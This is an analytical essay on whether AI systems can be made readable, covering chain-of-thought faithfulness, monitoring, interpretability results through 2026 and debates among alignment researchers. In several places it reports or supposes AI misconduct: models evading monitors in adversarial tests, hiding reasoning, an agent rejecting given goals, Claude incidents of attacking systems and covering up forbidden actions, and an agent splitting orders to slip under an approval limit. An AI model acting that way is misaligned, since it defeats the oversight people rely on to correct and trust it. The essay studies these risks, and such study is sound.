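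The scaffold of a current agent still supplies tools, stores memories and can block an action, but most of the planning now happens in the model's own chain of thought. People can still read that chain, but they did not write the procedure that generates it. With Herd's 2023 agent, they could at least have read the rule for when to think again, whereas a reasoning model learns when to do so.

### Whether the text can be trusted

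A chain of thought is useful for inspection only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an early test in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and they add that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. That seems too optimistic, because an agent that reads emails and web pages will regularly come across other people's opinions.

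AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that Herd discusses, tests whether models decline to answer or ask for clarification when a question has no answer or lacks necessary details. Models trained to reason often did worse than models without that training. In several cases, a model expressed doubt in its chain of thought and then gave a confident answer. Reading the reasoning would have revealed more than reading the answer alone, which supports Herd's approach. But his self-checks also require the agent to act on the doubts it writes down. Having a script halt the agent whenever a reviewer finds serious doubt would be safer than relying on the model to halt itself.

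The leading models were still reasoning in readable text in September 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that reading this text is critical to how the company studies its newest models, the GPT-6 Astra class. One of Herd's worries in 2023 was that a model might hide one line of reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model does this. The company also found that models of this class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests.

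Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A commenter in the discussion with Christiano had similarly argued that models need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems and can handle the rest internally. If so, each more capable model will write down a smaller share of its work.

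OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought faithful by not grading it. If training punished bad thoughts, a model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it could read the chain of thought but hid it from users, mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure.

This policy conflicts with part of Herd's later work. *System 2 alignment* suggests training a model with a reward that depends on whether its chain of thought was honest or followed the developer's instructions. OpenAI's policy is meant to prevent that kind of pressure. Herd's other proposal, in which a separate reviewer reads a plan and can block it, avoids the problem as long as nobody uses the reviewer's verdicts for training.

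### Herd's later doubts

Herd adjusted his position as agents changed. In *System 2 alignment*, he called his earlier picture of scripted reviews somewhat out of date, though he thought much of the logic also applied to reviews that a model learns through training. He hoped a fresh copy of a model could interpret reasoning that people could no longer follow. But he warned that intensive training might move nearly all the useful thinking into the network's internal states, which would make it very hard to tell whether safety checks that seemed to work really did.

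Herd has a deeper doubt about the goals themselves. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) imagines a future agent named SuperClaude that is helpful, honest and good at long tasks. After finishing a subgoal, it asks why it was doing it and concludes that the subgoal served the user's request. It then asks why it follows users' requests, but its prompt contains no answer. Its training has given it many habits that amount to goals, and no one knows what it would conclude from examining them.

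The agent might decide that being helpful was its goal all along. But Herd also lists less welcome conclusions. For example, the agent might notice that a script keeps inserting a goal into its thoughts and reject that goal as attempted mind control. In 2023 he had recommended such reminders to keep the agent on course. He had also hoped that an agent would naturally stabilise the goals people gave it as it grew smarter. He now thinks it would probably examine which goals are really its own before protecting any of them.

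That makes the English goal less informative than it looked. An inspector who reads it learns what somebody asked the agent to do, but the agent's behaviour also depends on goals in the trained network that nobody wrote down. Herd still thinks people should monitor chains of thought. He expects monitoring to delay dangerous reasoning about goals, perhaps long enough to get the agent's help with alignment, but not to work indefinitely. He writes that without reasonably faithful reasoning, his hopes for aligning AGI based on language models "plummet".

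Herd expresses a narrower hope in his profile, which lists posts up to September 2026. He thinks people can probably align language-model agents until they are about as competent and autonomous as a human, after which "it gets really dicey". He would make following instructions the agent's central goal. This approach eases the conflict he noticed in his 2023 footnote, since an agent whose only goal is to follow instructions has no separate goal to defend against its users. The approach also gives great power to whoever issues the instructions.

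Herd puts humanity's long-term odds of survival at around 50 percent and says he would stop AGI development if he could. He sees no way to get everyone to stop, so he increasingly suspects that people should deliberately build human-like agents that think in English, which seem easier to align than other kinds of AGI. He is not yet helping to build them, because too few people have examined the idea closely enough for him to know whether it is wishful thinking.

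## Does explicit structure make a capable system readable?

Goertzel and Herd hope people will be able to check an AGI by reading what it has stored. The main objection is that a readable statement can still mislead people about what the system knows or will do.

### What a label guarantees

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses a small Bayes net to illustrate the problem. In this net, the season influences whether it rains and whether somebody runs the sprinkler. Either can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. A program can use the net to calculate, for example, the probability that it rained if the pavement is wet.

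Wentworth points out that the calculation never uses the words that make the diagram look easy to read. The program would give the same answers if all five names were random strings. With other names, the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Suppose a system learns its variable "rain" from a moisture sensor on the lawn. The sprinkler also wets the sensor, so on a dry morning an inspector may read "rain: true" and believe it. To discover the mistake, the inspector has to compare the variable with the weather. They would have to do the same for a neuron that seemed to detect rain, which is why Wentworth thinks the two kinds of system pose basically the same problem. He even suggests we are lucky that neural networks are winning, because no one is tempted to think they already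 understand an unlabelled neuron.

Some commenters replied that programmers can make a label true, for example by connecting "rain" to a working rain gauge. Wentworth answered that people can't build a whole system by hand that solves the problems networks solve, so the fair comparison is with a structure that the system has largely generated itself. He granted that labels go wrong much more often in such a system than in a hand-written one of the same size. Hand-written programs have the problem too, since many ordinary bugs arise when a variable stops matching its name.

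Another commenter pointed out that "interpretable" can mean that people can trace how the parts of a system produce its output, or that they know what those parts stand for. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to trace even if somebody has mislabelled the questions. Explicit structure helps a lot with tracing, as ACT-R's log of rules shows. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known method of probabilistic inference over an enormous learned diagram, that would be a major advance even if nobody had yet read the diagram. The designers of an explicit system would know from the start which method it used. Wentworth at least partly accepted this argument.

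His title is therefore too strong, as a later reviewer of the post complained. If one system solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers and a neural network needs 5,000, the smaller system is easier to interpret. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can read either, even though one is still a thousand times smaller. The reviewer expected an explicit system to be closer to the trillion-number case by the time it reached AGI.

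### Would equal knowledge be equally hard to read?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, also focuses on the size of an AGI's knowledge. 1a3orn attributes the opacity of language models to their subject matter, rather than to the "giant inscrutable matrices", or tables of numbers, that alignment writers often blame. A network trained on images learns to detect lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. A network trained on everything people have written has to represent everything they write about, including things that could never exist. 1a3orn expects that any system able to predict text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever it was built from.

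1a3orn also thinks that the matrices in a neural network are easier to study than the human brain, the other general intelligence we know of. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection can take a lot of work. Researchers can copy a neural network, stop it at any point and read every number in it. By 2023 they had found a "Pokemon" neuron, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving program by changing one internal value.

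The neuroscience-minded alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same argument about knowledge with an example. Suppose an AGI knows that tires are usually black. If programmers wrote that fact into its source code, they would also have to add exceptions, such as muddy tires, and do the same for everything else in the world. The code would become too long to understand. If the AGI learned the fact instead, its learning algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's was too, and that didn't make what GPT-3 learned easy to understand. Byrnes doubts that a small number of learned parameters would be enough. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a system with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word and everything the adult knows about it.

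These arguments are persuasive about the volume of knowledge, but the same knowledge can be easier or harder to read depending on how it is organized. One commenter agreed with 1a3orn that no inherently readable alternative was likely to work, but objected that networks are "weird and cursed" in ways that the subject matter doesn't explain. In particular, a network seems to pack several unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. 1a3orn accepted that the post had made interpretability sound too easy.

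In a different reply, a commenter argued that if interpretability succeeds, researchers will have translated a network into an explicit description of the algorithm it runs. That description would itself be a design for a readable AI, which raises the question of whether people could have written it directly. The commenter compared interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its machine code, and thought that programmers who understood the problem could find the algorithm with less computation than blind training needs.

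1a3orn replied that a readable version might exist but be practically impossible to find without training a network first. Many networks have an exact equivalent as a decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and a method that searches for trees directly might never find it. Another commenter pointed out that chess programs with handwritten rules for judging positions played well for years before neural networks replaced them. That shows that building a system without first training a network can work in a narrow field. It is weaker evidence about an AGI, which would have to know about much more than chess, and even the commenter expected this approach to succeed mainly in a world where people had given up on networks.

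### Simple learners that become complicated

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, doubts that a system will stay readable just because its designers keep the learning algorithm simple and understand it deeply. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), he writes that he thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise.

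Part of his case rests on a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006. The complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any program that predicts such sequences, a second program can run it and always print the opposite of the digit it predicts next. The predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong, yet the second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a 1,000-bit predictor must fail on some sequence whose complexity is barely above 1,000 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

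The theorem concerns the worst case, and the world was not designed to make predictions fail. The theorem also sets a minimum length, but something long can still be readable, as a telephone directory is to anyone looking up a number. Wyeth's more direct argument for unreadability is that efficient storage removes regularities. A perfectly compressed file looks random to anyone without the program that unpacks it. Designers could store knowledge less efficiently to keep it readable, but the system would use more memory and run more slowly, and if it could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to undo the change.

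Wyeth also doubts that knowing a short algorithm would let us predict what the finished system will pursue. We can write down the exact rule that trains a language model to predict the next word, but the model may develop aims of its own during training. He suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have this problem too. But he thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to much safer designs, because designers could make better choices about what the system optimises. A commenter added that designers can rule out particular failures in a system they understand well. For example, if they put tight limits on the probabilities an AI uses, nobody can manipulate it with a tiny chance of a vast reward.

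### What readable alternative did Yudkowsky want?

In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) responded to a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers and the prospects of humans securing them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Byrnes could not work out what Yudkowsky would have preferred. He thought a diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no better, because a reader learns nothing from a line such as "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034".

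One commenter answered with the engineering rule that the way to make a complex product secure is to restrict how people build it, rather than try to secure it afterwards. A programmer who uses a suitable language and simple patterns can often prove that a program is secure, but proving this about an unknown program from the internet may be hopeless. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to write code that certainly stops, while for some existing programs nobody can tell in practice whether they ever will.

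This is the best of the replies because it doesn't require anyone to read what the system has learned. For example, designers could let the part that learns about the world write to memory but never to the goals or the program code. That restriction would hold even if people couldn't understand any of the records in memory. But the system could still form a harmful plan with the powers it has, and a design that lets an AGI rewrite itself, as Hyperon's does, gives up much of the protection.

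Another commenter thought Yudkowsky might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores concepts in a known format. Even if there were a billion concepts, designers would know what one looks like in memory and how the system uses it. Hyperon's AtomSpace follows this idea. Wentworth's objection still applies, because the format shows which records are concepts but not what each one represents.

Others in the discussion were willing to accept an AGI whose model of the world was unreadable, as long as its values were readable. They reasoned that an AGI would understand many things that people don't, but its values could be much simpler. This view fits Yudkowsky's willingness to put a statistical vision system inside a friendly AI. It also fits the Institute's demand for goals that survive self-modification, since a proof that the goals survive could hold even if nobody could understand the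 system's later versions.

Values refer to things in the world, so even a readable instruction to protect people has to use the system's own concept of a person, which sits in the unreadable part and, as Herd warned, may not match ours. Odd beliefs can also distort good values. One commenter imagined an AI that wants only paperclips but believes it lives in a simulation, whose owners will make real paperclips if it performs some unrelated act. Its goal would be perfectly legible, but knowing it would hardly help anyone predict the AI's behaviour. The commenter who had proposed replacing a model's learned values with readable ones accepted much of this. He hoped researchers could instead locate the concept of corrigibility in the model and build on that, though he thought it would be harder to find.

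A language model mixes knowledge and decision-making in the same network, so Herd's agent can have a separate, readable statement of its goal but no separate component that decides how to act on it.

### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

Wentworth has also argued that a system made of readable parts can be unreadable. He understands transistors, how they make up a processor, how software turns Python into instructions for the processor, and how to write and train a neural network in Python, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network. Checking every logic gate while a malicious program runs would confirm that the gates work properly, but would do almost nothing to stop the program.

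Other writers replied that people already build huge systems they can understand. A commenter on his post about labels cited the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, which are too large for one person to know completely but which their developers can inspect and change. Wentworth considers it an open research problem to get from readable parts to a readable whole, while one critic considered it mostly an engineering job. The two examples only partly support the critic, because people designed nearly everything in them, whereas an AGI's designers would have to keep a system understandable while its parts continued to learn.

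If developers train the whole system end to end, as Habryka expected, the parts may learn to pass each other information that no designer intended, and the explicit structure becomes a less reliable guide to what each part does. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that training each part separately, for a job that people have defined, should make a system more interpretable to some degree.

Language-model agents pass information between their parts in English, and Wentworth thinks natural language loses too much for this to work well. Customers often fail to explain to a seller what they want, even though both understand every word. An agent that summarises a request and passes the summary to its next step can lose the user's intention in the same way, even though each step looks sensible.

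Small failures also accumulate. If each step of an agent's written reasoning had a 98 percent chance of being faithful, and failures were independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a plan were faithful would be about 36 percent (0.98^50). For the whole plan to reach 95 percent, each step would need about a 99.9 percent chance of being faithful. These figures are invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. This dependence could help if failures cluster in a few bad runs, or hurt if a model misreports mainly the steps it has a reason to hide.

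Even if a system reported every action accurately, an inspector could miss what the actions add up to. A purchasing agent that needs approval for any order above $250 could place 40 orders of $200 for computing time. Every line in its log would be true and within the rules. An inspector would have to add up the lines to notice that the agent had spent $8,000, and then ask what the computing time was for.

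### Reading trained networks in late 2026

If explicit systems become harder to read as they learn, their advantage over neural networks depends on how well researchers can read those networks. Two leading groups have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had also aimed to decompose models completely, but Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

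One of Lindsey's reasons matches Pachocki's concern about written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so the team wants to monitor the network's internal activity as well. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

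Some of the new tools turn internal states into words. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text, and reports finding a "workspace" in the model that holds thoughts absent from its output. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes to the model's state partway through its calculation would affect what it writes, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing. In an early result published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by sorting internal states into groups and mostly ignoring the groups that gave poor readings. Such tools let researchers read a network's internal states much as they can read ACT-R's buffers, but the words are estimates that researchers have to check.

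Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both have. He also describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Somebody who saw only the final stage might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

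Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative response, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

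In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers each time it ran, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and describe them in plain language. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73 percent of the performance that such a simulation could restore at best.

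The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one and would be harder to tell from one about Utah. Still, this is the kind of check that Wentworth asked for. Tigges and colleagues tested their labels against what the neurons did, whereas a programmer's label records what the programmer meant.

Other researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things. A person can know the main job of nearly every neuron without knowing how millions of them together produce a decision, which is Wentworth's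 problem of composition. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and calls for tests on nonsense, unfamiliar patterns and malicious prompts, where a model is more likely to behave unexpectedly.

If Cammarata is right, 1a3orn's argument becomes stronger, because more of the difficulty of interpreting a network comes from the amount of knowledge it contains, and less from its form, than researchers thought. Storing concepts in a known format would then help less than it would if superposition were real and widespread.

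Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a large explicit system such as Cyc or Hyperon. In arguing that Hyperon is observable, Goertzel describes what its components should let people see, but he does not test how well inspectors do. Researchers could adapt Goodfire's method by hiding the names of items in the AtomSpace, describing each item from how the system uses it, and checking how often the description matches the name. The test would be most informative on a Hyperon system that had learned most of its concepts itself. Cyc would be a poor subject because people wrote so much of its knowledge by hand.
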